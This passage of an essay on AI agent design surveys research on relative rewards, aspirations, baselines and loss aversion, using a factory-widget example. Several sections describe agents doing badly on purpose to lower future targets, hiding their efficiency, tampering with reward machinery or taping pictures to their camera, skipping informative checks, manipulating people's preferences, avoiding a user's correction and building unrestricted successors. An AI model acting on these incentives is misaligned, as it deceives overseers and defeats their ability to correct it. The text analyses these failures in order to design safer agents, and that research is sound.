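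Dubey and colleagues treat the agent's total f as its happiness, and their most successful agents tended to be moderately unhappy. Petrowski and Gašić found something similar. In the world with moving food, their best chronic-pain agent with ordinary reward and Expect scored 4,215, against 3,814 for the version with a more informative pain signal. But the higher-scoring agent's "well-being" was below zero except on the food, where it rose to about zero.

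### Aspirations that change with experience

Dubey and colleagues also tested changing aspirations in a simpler task, where the agent chooses repeatedly among ten options with random payoffs. The best option paid 1 on average, and the others ranged from −1 to 0.9. Over 5,000 choices, an agent with plain reward earned 4,384, one with a fixed aspiration of 3.5 earned 4,649, and one whose aspiration rose in stages from 2 to 3.5 earned 4,796. An agent using UCB, a standard exploration method that favours options tried less often, earned more still, 4,876.

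When the other options paid between 0.87 and 0.97 on average, aspirations made no useful difference to what the agent earned. It earned 4,792 with plain reward, 4,786 with the fixed aspiration and 4,791 with the changing one. But because the fixed aspiration was 3.5 and the average payoff was just under 1, the agent's reward measured against that aspiration was about −2.5 per choice. Dubey and colleagues compare this to the "paradox of choice", in which people with many similar options become dissatisfied without choosing any better.

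In another version, all the payoffs drifted at random throughout the agent's life. An agent with a fixed aspiration scored 30,880, less than the 32,220 scored by an agent using plain reward. The best agent, at 34,609, had an aspiration that started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 with every choice. If this agent hasn't tried an option for a while, it last updated its estimate of that option when its aspiration was lower, so the option begins to look attractive again and the agent checks it. This agent outperformed all the others even though its relative reward kept falling. By the end, its aspiration was about 26.5, while it had averaged only about 7 points per choice.

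The designer set that schedule in advance. An agent can also adjust its aspirations to its own payoffs, as in Börgers and Sarin's *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (2000). Their learner is simpler. It repeats choices that pay more than its aspiration level and avoids choices that pay less. If the best option pays 10 and the aspiration is stuck at 12, the learner avoids even the best option. Letting the aspiration drift towards actual payoffs solves this.

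But Börgers and Sarin show that it also leads to *probability matching*, where the learner chooses each option roughly in proportion to how often it succeeds. Suppose one option succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%. A learner that always chose the better option would succeed 70% of the time, but one that chose it 70% of the time would succeed only 58% of the time. The matching learner falls short of the maximum because it sometimes chooses the worse option, not because it avoids extreme outcomes.

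In *Case Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler argue that a decision maker should adjust its aspirations towards the best average performance so far, because that is what it can reasonably hope for. Under this rule, each lasting improvement raises the standard for later performance.

### Goals that lose their pull

In the experiments so far, the designer chose the task and the agent could only get better at it. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) considers an agent that chooses its own goals. Each goal is a state g that gives a reward of 1 when the agent is in it and 0 otherwise. If the agent chose the goal with the highest return, it would keep choosing the nearest easy one. Gershman proposes that it instead choose the goal with the highest *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the prediction errors it can expect while pursuing that goal.

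As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate estimates in this sum cancel. Only the rewards and the starting estimate are left, so the expected total is

U = V − V̂

where V is the true expected return and V̂ is what the agent predicted at the start. The derivation requires V̂ to stay fixed, or change slowly, while the errors add up. (An agent that can plan around changes in its own estimates raises the separate problem of moving baselines.)

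Once the agent has chosen a goal, V̂ is a constant, so maximising U is the same as maximising V, and the agent pursues the goal as hard as it would without the baseline. Subtracting V̂ matters only when the agent compares goals, because each goal has its own V̂. Suppose the factory agent can already make 100 widgets reliably, with V = V̂ = 0.9. It is less good at making 200, with V = 0.5, but its expectation is lower still, with V̂ = 0.2. Making 100 therefore scores 0 and making 200 scores 0.3, so the agent chooses 200. Once it has mastered that, V̂ rises to match V, the score drops to 0, and the agent needs another goal.

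Gershman sees this as an advantage, because an agent that keeps looking for things it can't yet do will go on learning. It might be a drawback for a factory owner who wants 100 widgets every day, because the agent loses interest in the job as soon as it can do it well and may then do something unrelated to what the owner wants.

Gershman also describes a mixture of the two aims, V − (1 − α)V̂, where α runs from 0 (prediction error only) to 1 (value only). With α = 0.5, the familiar goal scores 0.45 and the harder one 0.4, so the agent keeps making 100 widgets. But once the agent's estimates are accurate for every goal, the mixture becomes αV. For any α above 0, this ranks goals in the same order as V, so the agent ranks them as an ordinary maximiser would.

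One objection to letting agents choose their own rewards is that they could make everything rewarding. Gershman replies that such an agent would soon expect the reward everywhere, and its prediction errors would vanish. He also argues that trying to keep the errors high by learning slowly would reduce the value the agent achieves. The second reply is less convincing for an agent that keeps one set of estimates for choosing actions and another, deliberately low, for scoring itself, because it could act competently and still get positive prediction errors.

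The framework is also hard to put into practice, because the agent has to predict where its predictions are too low, and if it knew V it could simply correct V̂. Gershman says the framework is not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm. In a related method, *MAGELLAN* (2025), a language-model agent learns to predict its own progress on different goals and practises those where it expects to improve most. It mastered every goal in a test world called Little-Zoo, where earlier methods failed unless they received extensive expert knowledge.

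### Weaker attachment, endless striving

Habituation does weaken an agent's attachment to particular rewards. An agent that values the food at 1.04 gives up on an empty square much sooner than one that values it at 100, which could help designers who want to redirect an agent. Gershman's agent goes further and drops a goal because it has succeeded.

But an agent can lose interest in one reward and still seek others. A person who is bored with a dish may order a different one, while a person who is full stops eating. In Dubey and colleagues' experiments, the agents that moved on fastest when the food changed location also collected the most food. Gershman makes the similar point that people often choose arbitrary goals and pursue them doggedly. Gershman's example is Bruce Masters, who had visited 46,495 pubs by 2014.

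The experiments don't show how such agents would behave when excess is possible. No square in the grid worlds gave more than 1 point per step, so agents could do nothing like making 1,000 cardboard widgets, and collecting more food never did any harm. Dubey and colleagues see a parallel with human overconsumption. They suggest that habituation and comparison may be deeply entrenched in people because they are so useful for learning, which would make overconsumption harder to reduce.

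## Can an agent gain by shifting its own baseline?

When an agent's past results set its baseline, a bad result makes the baseline easier to beat next time. An agent that foresees this might do badly on purpose. This usually doesn't benefit the agent in a task that never ends, but it can when there is a deadline or the comparison is one-sided.

### A running average in a task that never ends

Suppose the factory agent's baseline b is a running average of its daily reward r. After each day, the baseline moves a fraction η (eta) of the way towards that day's reward:

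b′ = b + η(r − b)

The agent receives r − b each day and knows how b will move. With η = 0.1, an extra widget earns 1 point today, but it raises tomorrow's baseline by 0.1, the next day's by 0.09, the one after that by 0.081, and so on. The discounted cost of these increases is

γη + γ²η(1 − η) + γ³η(1 − η)² + … = γη / (1 − γ(1 − η))

Subtracting this from the original point leaves the net value of the widget:

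(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − η))

This factor is the same every day, because every day has an endless future over which the penalty accumulates. The starting baseline b₀ also lowers the agent's return by b₀ / (1 − γ(1 − η)), whatever the agent does. The agent's return is therefore the ordinary return times a positive factor, minus a constant, so the best policy doesn't change.

With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.01/0.109, or about 0.09. Suppose the factory normally makes 100 widgets a day, its baseline is 100, and the agent closes it on Monday to make the rest of the week look better. The agent loses 100 points on Monday. The baseline is then 90 on Tuesday and 91 on Wednesday. The gains from this lower baseline are worth about 91 points after discounting, so the agent recovers most of its loss but never all of it.

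A slower baseline shrinks rewards less. With η = 0.001 and the same γ, the factor is 0.91, so the baseline acts almost like a fixed one. Rewards shrink more for a more patient agent, because it gives more weight to later rewards, which the raised baseline reduces. With γ = 0.999 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.01.

### When the shrinkage matters

Shrinking every reward by the same factor doesn't change the agent's choices if everything the agent cares about is part of r. It matters when a penalty isn't measured against the baseline. Suppose a night shift makes 10 extra widgets a day, but the designer separately deducts 2 points a day for the electricity it uses. With γ = 0.99, the extra widgets are worth 1,000 points over the agent's lifetime and the deductions total 200, so an ordinary agent runs the night shift. Under the running average, the widgets are worth only 92 points and the deductions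 still total 200, so the agent doesn't run it.

A separate penalty for side effects would likewise count about 11 times as much relative to widgets. This reduces optimisation pressure, but the designer could get the same effect by making the penalty 11 times as large. And it doesn't deter extreme plans that carry no separate penalty. If making cardboard widgets carries no penalty, the agent still makes 1,000 of them.

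The result also depends on counting both gains and losses. If the baseline is yesterday's output and the agent gets points only for beating it, a factory that makes 100 widgets every day earns nothing after the first day. One that alternates between 0 and 100 earns 100 points every other day while making half as many widgets. The one-sided progress bonus has the same flaw.

### A task with a deadline

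A deadline changes the answer because the task may end before the higher baseline created by earlier success has lowered later rewards enough to cancel the gain. Suppose the task lasts four days, there is no discounting (γ = 1), η = 0.5 and the baseline starts at 0. The agent can make 10 widgets on the first day or 2 on the last.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
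| Early plan: widgets | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Early plan: baseline | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | |
| Early plan: relative reward | 10 | −5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| Late plan: widgets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Late plan: baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Late plan: relative reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The agent prefers the late plan, although that plan produces a fifth as many widgets. A widget made on day 1 raises the next three baselines by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which reduces its net value to 0.125. A widget made on day 2 has a net value of 0.25, one made on day 3 has 0.5, and one made on day 4 has 1.

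By the update rule, r − b equals (b′ − b)/η, so the daily relative rewards add up to the total change in the baseline, divided by η. The agent is therefore maximising its final running average, in which early work has little weight. (Without discounting, this reward is a potential-based shaping bonus with no ordinary reward to add it to.) An agent that could store widgets would have a reason to hold back deliveries until the last day.

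In a long task, the distortion occurs mostly near the end. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, a widget is worth 0.12 with thirty days left, 0.38 with ten days left and 1 on the last day.

Gershman cites studies in which people made similar choices, preferring payments that rose over time even when the total was lower. He attributes this to prediction errors, which roughly track how fast an agent's estimate of future reward is rising. An agent that seeks prediction errors therefore prefers steady improvement over a high level.

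Gershman's agent could also gain by avoiding information. If its estimates are too optimistic, it can expect negative prediction errors when it learns the truth, so it has a reason to delay learning it. In the factory, it might avoid a stock count that would reveal a half-empty warehouse. Gershman cites people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

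### The ratchet effect

The same problem arises in planned economies. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) writes that economic planners almost always base future targets partly on current performance. A firm then has to weigh a higher reward now against harder targets later. Workers and firms also have to put in effort, which the target doesn't adjust for, so they have a reason to hold back even if the arrangement never ends.

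*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner that doesn't know how productive a firm is and can't promise to ignore what it learns. Suppose 100 widgets would cost an efficient factory 50 and an inefficient one 80. If the planner can't tell which type the factory is and needs the widgets either way, it pays 80, which leaves an efficient factory with a surplus of 30. If the factory reveals its efficiency in the first year, the planner can remove that surplus by offering 50 in the second, so the factory may hide how efficient it is.

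Here the baseline moves because someone draws a conclusion about the agent's ability, whereas a running average moves by a fixed rule. A designer who sets an AI agent's target based on its test results is in the planner's position.

Freixas and colleagues find that the planner may raise the first-year payment per unit above what would be best for a single year, to give an efficient firm a reason to reveal that it is efficient. This strengthens the incentive to produce, which is the opposite of what a designer who wants a moderate agent is trying to do.

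The effect also appears in experiments. Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, paid people for each unit of real work and found strong evidence that they restricted their output. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, also found substantial ratchet effects, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. This remedy is hard to apply to an agent in training, which can't leave for a better employer. Having several agents may still help. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) studies an employer who contracts with many workers at once, which can give the employer a lasting reason to keep paying the efficient workers after they have revealed that they are efficient.

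### Choosing which standard to learn

Some agents have to learn their reward while they act. If the factory agent gets its target by asking a manager, and it knows that one manager would say 100 and another 50, it can get the easier target by asking the second manager.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, call such a learning process *riggable*, meaning that the agent's policy can change the reward it expects to end up with. Their example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as its goal. The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Becoming a banker earns 10 points under the banker reward, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward, so the child does best by asking the mother. It would still ask her if doing so lost it 1 point under either reward, because it would end up with 9 points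 instead of 1. Yet asking the father and becoming a banker anyway would then score higher under both rewards.

An agent can gain by manipulating its reward even when it can't change the reward it learns on average. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player that is assigned a colour by a coin toss and rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, there is an even chance that it will want white to win, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent still reverses the reward, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

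The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that facts about the world determine the reward and the agent can only learn them. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what was in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence the reward. If it refers to what will be there in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. If it refers to what would have been there had nobody switched the agent on, the agent no longer gains by writing a message.

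An experiment tested these ideas with Q-learning in a small grid, where the agent could walk to either parent, to some money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent got the average of the two rewards. The experiment compared this ordinary agent with a counterfactual one, whose reward was set by what the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her.

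In one version, the mother would certainly say "banker". The counterfactual agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary agent scored 9.5 because it first walked over to hear an answer it could already predict. In another version, both parents would say "doctor". The counterfactual agent took the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The ordinary agent took the money without asking either parent and gave itself 4.9, though it had earned −0.1 under the doctor reward.

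When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the ordinary agent asked the father, who was closer. It scored 2.45 on average when judged by the mother's answer, while the counterfactual agent scored 5.0. But the mother's answer counted as correct only because the researchers had chosen a default policy that led to her. The counterfactual method stops the agent from choosing the standard it is judged by, but the designer then has to choose a good one.

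### Tampering with the comparison

An agent could also interfere with the machinery that computes its reward. Lowering the stored baseline by 100 raises the factory agent's reward as much as making 100 widgets does, so a relative reward adds another number that the agent has reason to tamper with.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when an agent has a reason to tamper with the process that produces its reward. The agent must be able to change that process, and the change must increase the reward it observes. They use causal diagrams to look for paths that lead from the agent's actions, through that process, to its reward. The agent can have a reason to tamper only if such a path exists, and even then it may not.

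One of their examples is a grid where the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward starts out favouring rocks. The agent can correct this mistake by walking past the user. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything.

Agents can also tamper with the information the reward function receives. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. A fixed baseline doesn't prevent this, since a false reading of 1,000 widgets still exceeds a fixed target of 100.

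Everitt and colleagues' main remedy for false readings is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its sensors show. An agent that knows it has taped a picture to the camera doesn't believe there are more diamonds. This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to corrupt them.

### A baseline out of the agent's reach

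The most direct way to stop an agent from shifting its baseline is to use one it can't affect, such as a fixed number. But a fixed number can become outdated. If demand falls to 50 widgets, an agent with a target of 100 will fill the warehouse with unwanted stock.

A baseline set from other people's results can adjust as conditions change. In a five-year study of a large travel company, described by IESE Business School, Carmen Aranda, Javier Arellano and Tony Dávila concluded that targets based on comparable colleagues work better than targets based only on an employee's own past results, because employees can't lower them by working less. Colleagues could still agree to slow down together, and an agent might find it easier to sabotage its rivals than to outperform them.

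A counterfactual baseline, based on what would have happened without the agent, can also change over time. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded against such a baseline may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it in the agent's absence. If the owner lowers the target because the agent has overfilled the warehouse, the agent may carry on as before, since the warehouse would not have been full without it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback. A process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance.

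A counterfactual standard also doesn't guarantee that the agent leaves people alone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. In one example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Without an AI assistant, he would keep his ambition and never act on it. An assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now dislikes it.

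### A frozen baseline

Designers can also let the baseline move but have the agent judge all its future results by the baseline's current value. Gershman's equation for expected prediction error relies on this, and Everitt and colleagues propose the same for whole reward functions. At each step, the agent plans with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by making a later one easier to satisfy.

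In the four-day example, an agent that judges every day by the starting baseline of 0 prefers 10 widgets at the start to 2 at the end, as it should. Freezing the baseline stops the agent from gaming it, but also removes the shrinkage, which turns the agent back into an ordinary maximiser. The night shift again gains 1,000 points and loses 200, so the agent runs it.

Freezing the baseline can also give an agent a reason to resist changes, if its score is not a straight-line function of the outcome and it foresees how its future self will behave. Suppose its score rises up to a target of 100 widgets and is flat above that, and the owner plans to send a message lowering the target to 50. After the change, the agent would be satisfied with 50 widgets. But 50 widgets scores −50 by today's target, so today's agent would prefer that the message never arrive. In the grid with rocks and diamonds,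 such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with freezing people's preferences. In their example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the system serves his preferences as they change, it loses 100 points at first by turning him and then gains 100 at each step after that, so its total is positive from the third step. Using Bob's initial preferences instead protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he already believes in conspiracies, the system has an incentive to keep him that way. Developers face a related choice when they decide how often to update a language model's reference policy.

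### Ignoring future baselines

Everitt and colleagues consider an agent with no incentive to resist correction, because it plans as if its current reward function will also guide all its future actions. Its plans leave out the effects of a change to the target, so it has no reason to stop the owner from making one. In the grid, this agent doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds as intended.

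Such an agent also has no reason to protect its target from accidents or other people's tampering. It can't prepare for changes, so if the owner plans to double the target next month, it won't order extra steel. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this approach with an uninfluenceable learning process. The agent would then anticipate ordinary updates to its reward, but wouldn't resist people changing the process itself. They also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If suppliers could see the factory's target and set their prices by it, the agent would have a separate reason to change the target.

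A cruder option is to make the agent ignore the future. An agent that cares only about today's r − b won't close on Monday to improve Tuesday's score, but it also won't buy a machine that pays for itself in a week. Carroll and colleagues show that short-sightedness can also encourage some kinds of influence on people. A recommender system that looks one step ahead recommends clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because users would lose trust. They conclude that no planning horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

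Whether a trained agent ignores its future baselines also depends on the learning method. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning agents may naturally ignore changes to their reward function, while agents trained with some versions of SARSA, a similar method that learns from the actions the agent later takes, may take them into account. A policy-gradient method that adds up r − b over a whole task can reinforce early success more weakly than the same success near the end, because early success lowers later scores by raising the baseline. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know the baseline exists.

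## What happens when losses count for more than gains?

People tend to be *loss-averse*, meaning that a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. A loss-averse agent is often cautious when it is ahead of its baseline, but under the best-known theory of loss aversion it gambles when it falls behind, so loss aversion may not stop it from choosing extreme plans.

### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 to explain choices that didn't fit the standard economic theory of risk. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) fitted a formula to the theory. A result x above the reference point has a value of x^0.88, and a result x below it has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88.

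The 2.25 is the weight on losses relative to equal gains. The exponent, 0.88, makes each further step away from the reference point matter slightly less than the one before, for both gains and losses.

These numbers are medians from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and certain sums. To accept a 50% chance of losing $100, the typical student wanted a 50% chance of winning $202. When the chance of winning or losing was at least 50%, the students avoided risk in 88% of their choices about gains but took risks in 87% of their choices about losses.

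The theory also says that people give small probabilities too much weight. The students valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, although it pays only $5 on average. When the probabilities were small, they mostly took risks to win money and avoided risks of losing it.

### Gambling to get back to the reference

Suppose the factory agent judges its output by this formula, with a reference of 100 widgets. In each row below, the certain output equals the average output of the gamble.

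| Certain output | Value | Even chance of | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25.7 | 180 or 100 | 23.6 |
| 60 | −57.8 | 100 or 20 | −53.2 |

Above the reference, the agent takes the certain 140. Below it, the agent gambles, because a shortfall of 80 feels less than twice as bad as a shortfall of 40. It would even turn down a certain 63 widgets for a gamble that averages 60. (These values leave out the weighting of probabilities, which makes the second gamble more attractive still.)

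The exponent causes this gambling, not the extra weight on losses. Both options in the second row involve only losses, so the 2.25 multiplies both and cancels out. If the exponent were 1, both options would be worth −90 before that weighting, and the agent would be indifferent. A designer who wants a cautious agent could therefore keep the loss weight and set the exponent to 1.

The curve also does little to restrain the reckless plan from the first factory example, which still beat a certain 110 widgets when losses counted double. By Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the plan is worth 134 and the certain output 7.6. The loss weight would have to be about 6.7 to reverse the choice, because the exponent hardly reduces the value of 900 extra widgets.

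### When the reference is what the agent expected

Prospect theory doesn't specify what the reference point is. Researchers often assume it is the status quo. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) propose that it is what the person recently expected. On their account, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 has suffered a loss, even if she had no salary before.

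In their model, people care about the outcome itself as well as about gains and losses. They correctly predict their own choices and pick the best plan they know they will carry out. When nothing is uncertain, such a person chooses what someone without loss aversion would. So an agent of this kind that knew what every plan would produce would still make as many widgets as possible.

When outcomes are uncertain, a person's expectations can reverse her choice. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Kőszegi and Rabin consider someone who can pay $55 to insure against an even chance of having to pay $100. If she expected to pay nothing, neither option can bring a gain, and she goes without insurance. If she expected to pay the $55, paying it is no loss, while going without insurance means an even chance of being $45 worse off or $55 better off than she expected. If losses count double, she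 then buys the insurance.

People are less averse to a risk they already expected, and those who expected very large risks are close to neutral about a small one. An agent that expects its income to swing widely may therefore be much less cautious about small gambles.

Kőszegi and Rabin cite evidence from the television game *Deal or No Deal*, in which a bank offers contestants a guaranteed sum in place of an unknown prize. Contestants turned down better offers after several rounds of bad news, which suggests they had become more willing to gamble.

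This is a problem for any reference that rises with success. Suppose the factory's output has grown from 100 widgets to 150, and the agent's reference has risen to match. A machine then breaks, and the agent can either settle for a certain 120 widgets or try a risky repair, with even chances of 150 and 90. With the old reference of 100, the certain 120 is worth 14.0 and the repair 7.1, so the agent would play safe. With the new reference, 120 counts as a loss even though it is more than the factory used to make. The certain 120 is now worth −44.9 and the repair −41.3, so the agent takes the risk.

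The danger passes if the reference falls again before the agent acts. Pagel, who applied a later version of the model to asset prices, finds that a loss-averse person wants to postpone unexpected cuts in consumption until the reference falls. An agent might likewise run down its stock of steel to keep output at 150 for a while.

In that later version, set out in Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (2008), changes in beliefs about the future also count as gains and losses, and bad news weighs more than good news. This gives even an agent with accurate expectations a reason to avoid information. If a stock check is equally likely to raise or lower the agent's forecast by 10 widgets, and bad news counts double, the check lowers the agent's reward by 5 points on average. The agent would rather skip the check unless it can use the result.

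### Training agents on prospect theory

*Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015), an early attempt to train agents this way, found two difficulties. The learner has to estimate the whole distribution of returns, not just the average, and the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) adapted policy-gradient training to the theory. They want agents to match people's attitudes to risk, not to limit how hard agents optimise. Their algorithm runs many episodes, sorts the returns, and updates the policy as usual, except that it replaces each return with a score. The score depends on how far the return is from the reference and how rare such returns are. Unlike changing the baseline in ordinary policy-gradient training, changing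 the reference can change which policy is best, because the score is a nonlinear function of the distance from the reference.

The agent also has to keep track of its reward so far. Suppose its reference is 500 widgets for the week, and on the last day it can either make 60 for certain or take an even chance of making 100 or 20. If it has already made 480, it does best to take the certain 60, which puts it 40 ahead. If it has made only 400, it does best to gamble, because only the gamble can bring it up to 500. The best choice can therefore differ even when the factory is in the same state. Lepel and Barakat prove that the agent needs to know only the current state, the time and the reward so far.

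The randomness comes from the weighting of probabilities. Suppose an agent at its reference point can accept a gamble with even chances of gaining 200 and losing 100. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, always refusing is worth 0 and always accepting is worth −14.2. But accepting at random 1% of the time is worth about +0.7, because the formula exaggerates a 0.5% chance of winning more than it exaggerates a 0.5% chance of losing. An agent that learned this policy would look careful in most tests but occasionally act recklessly. The example uses probabilities outside the range of 5% to 95%, where Tversky and Kahneman found the formula to be a good approximation.

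Under certain smoothness conditions, and with ever larger samples, Lepel and Barakat's algorithm converges to policies that no small adjustment would improve. These needn't be the best policies, so a trained agent may not behave as the theory of the optimum predicts. (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method for training language models, also borrows from prospect theory.)

### Loss aversion across several objectives

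Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, use a different curve to balance several objectives, such as getting a job done and not breaking anything. Their most successful function is called SFELLA, short for "split-function exp-log loss aversion". It converts the agent's score x on each objective as follows, and the agent maximises the sum:

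- f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0
- f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Raising a score from −3 to −2 adds 12.7 to the sum, while raising one from 3 to 4 adds only 0.22. The agent therefore prioritises whichever objective is doing worst. Unlike the curve in prospect theory, this one gets steeper as losses grow, so the agent doesn't seek risk when it is behind. The reference point is also fixed at zero, so the agent can't move it.

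Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA in four small grid worlds. In Breakable Bottles, an agent that carries two bottles may drop one, which breaks. Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle. In Doors, the agent can take a short cut through doors but should close them behind it. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the quickest way is to push the box into a corner, where it can't be moved out again.

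The agents received one reward for the task and another for avoiding side effects. The researchers judged them by a hidden score with a larger penalty for lasting side effects. The researchers compared SFELLA with adding the two rewards, and with a threshold method that first reduces side effects to an acceptable level, then pursues the task. The table gives average hidden scores after 5,000 episodes of training.

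| Task | Simple sum | Threshold | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 43.70 | 43.63 | 43.64 |
| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −4.00 | 40.00 | 4.36 |

In Doors, an agent that takes the short cut and leaves two doors open scores 25. SFELLA prevented this as well as the threshold did, and agents using it scored higher during training than agents using the threshold in every task but Sokoban. In Breakable Bottles, the average score over training was 6.54 with SFELLA and 1.81 with the threshold. Agents with a threshold sometimes got stuck holding two bottles because they would not risk dropping one and could not put one down.

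In Sokoban, SFELLA mostly failed. An agent scores −4 if it pushes the box into the corner and 40 if it moves the box safely. SFELLA averaged 4.36, so about four runs in five probably ended with the box in the corner. It scored 40 when the researchers made the side-effect reward ten times as large, so the designer still has to get the relative size of the rewards right.

Units matter for the same reason. Suppose the factory agent applies SFELLA to the difference between its output and 100 widgets. If it measures that difference in hundreds of widgets, the reckless plan is worth 0.29 and the certain 110 widgets 0.10, so it chooses the reckless plan. If it measures in fifties, the reckless plan is worth −1.72 and the certain 110 widgets 0.18, so it chooses the certain output. Smith and colleagues designed the function for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3. They suggest rescaling each objective,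 but didn't test this.

Another experiment compared SFELLA with an older function called MORE, which levels off completely at high scores. The agent had to balance food and drink, which ran down, and could also collect gold, which didn't. When a visit to the gold earned 16 times as much reward as a visit to the food, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold and the MORE agent spent 40. As the gold became more valuable, the MORE agent's visits to it increased and then declined.

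Smith and colleagues count the extra gold as an advantage of SFELLA, since the agent gave up only a little food and drink for it. But MORE's behaviour is more useful for limiting optimisation, because no amount of gold can outweigh some losses under MORE. SFELLA's logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit, so enough gold can always outweigh a given loss elsewhere.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent cautious by changing its beliefs rather than its rewards. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of high rewards, it believes it has little to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose.

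Suppose L = 999 and the agent's usual routine reliably earns 0.9 per step. A new plan could earn at most 1 per step, but it might instead lead to −999 per step for ever. The agent rejects the plan unless it thinks the chance of that outcome is below 0.01%.

The agent can't rule out such a disaster because it is a version of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. One such program might behave exactly like the real factory until someone first buys cardboard, and then give −L for ever. If nobody has bought cardboard yet, this program fits all the agent's experience. The easier the triggering event is to describe, the shorter the program and the more weight the agent gives to the disaster.

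A second safeguard is a mentor, which could be a person or a trusted AI policy. At each step, the agent predicts the discounted average of its future rewards. If this is −1 or less, the mentor chooses the next action. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the mentor to take over. An agent with prospect theory's curve might start gambling when its prospects look this bad, but here the mentor decides what to do. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.

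Ebtekar and Cohen prove two main results, the first of which concerns capability. It assumes that the real environment is among those the agent considers and never gives a negative reward. If the agent also calls on its best mentor often enough, it learns to do at least as well as that mentor at almost every step. The number of exceptions among the first T steps grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3), so their share shrinks towards zero.

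The second result, on safety, covers any event that a program can recognise from the history of actions, observations and rewards. If L is large enough for the length of that program, the agent never triggers the event by its own choice until a mentor has triggered it. This makes the agent safe only if the mentors never cause a catastrophe themselves, and they may have to act in situations that the agent has created.

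Raising L makes the agent safer but can make it less capable. Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L needed to guard against it, so ten more bits require an L about 1,000 times as large. Several terms in the bound on how far the agent falls short of its mentors grow with the square of L, so those terms become about a million times as large. The agent might then need an impractically long time to catch up with its mentors.

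Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can't be built, because no computer can run AIXI exactly. They report no experiments, but they hope that neural networks, which seem to share AIXI's bias toward simple explanations, could approximate it.

Even the ideal agent has drawbacks. It treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may be unable to do anything much better than its mentors. If "more than 200 widgets in a day" is simple enough to describe, the agent won't make that many until a mentor has, whether the widgets are steel or cardboard. It could also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

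## Does a set point make an agent stop when it has enough?

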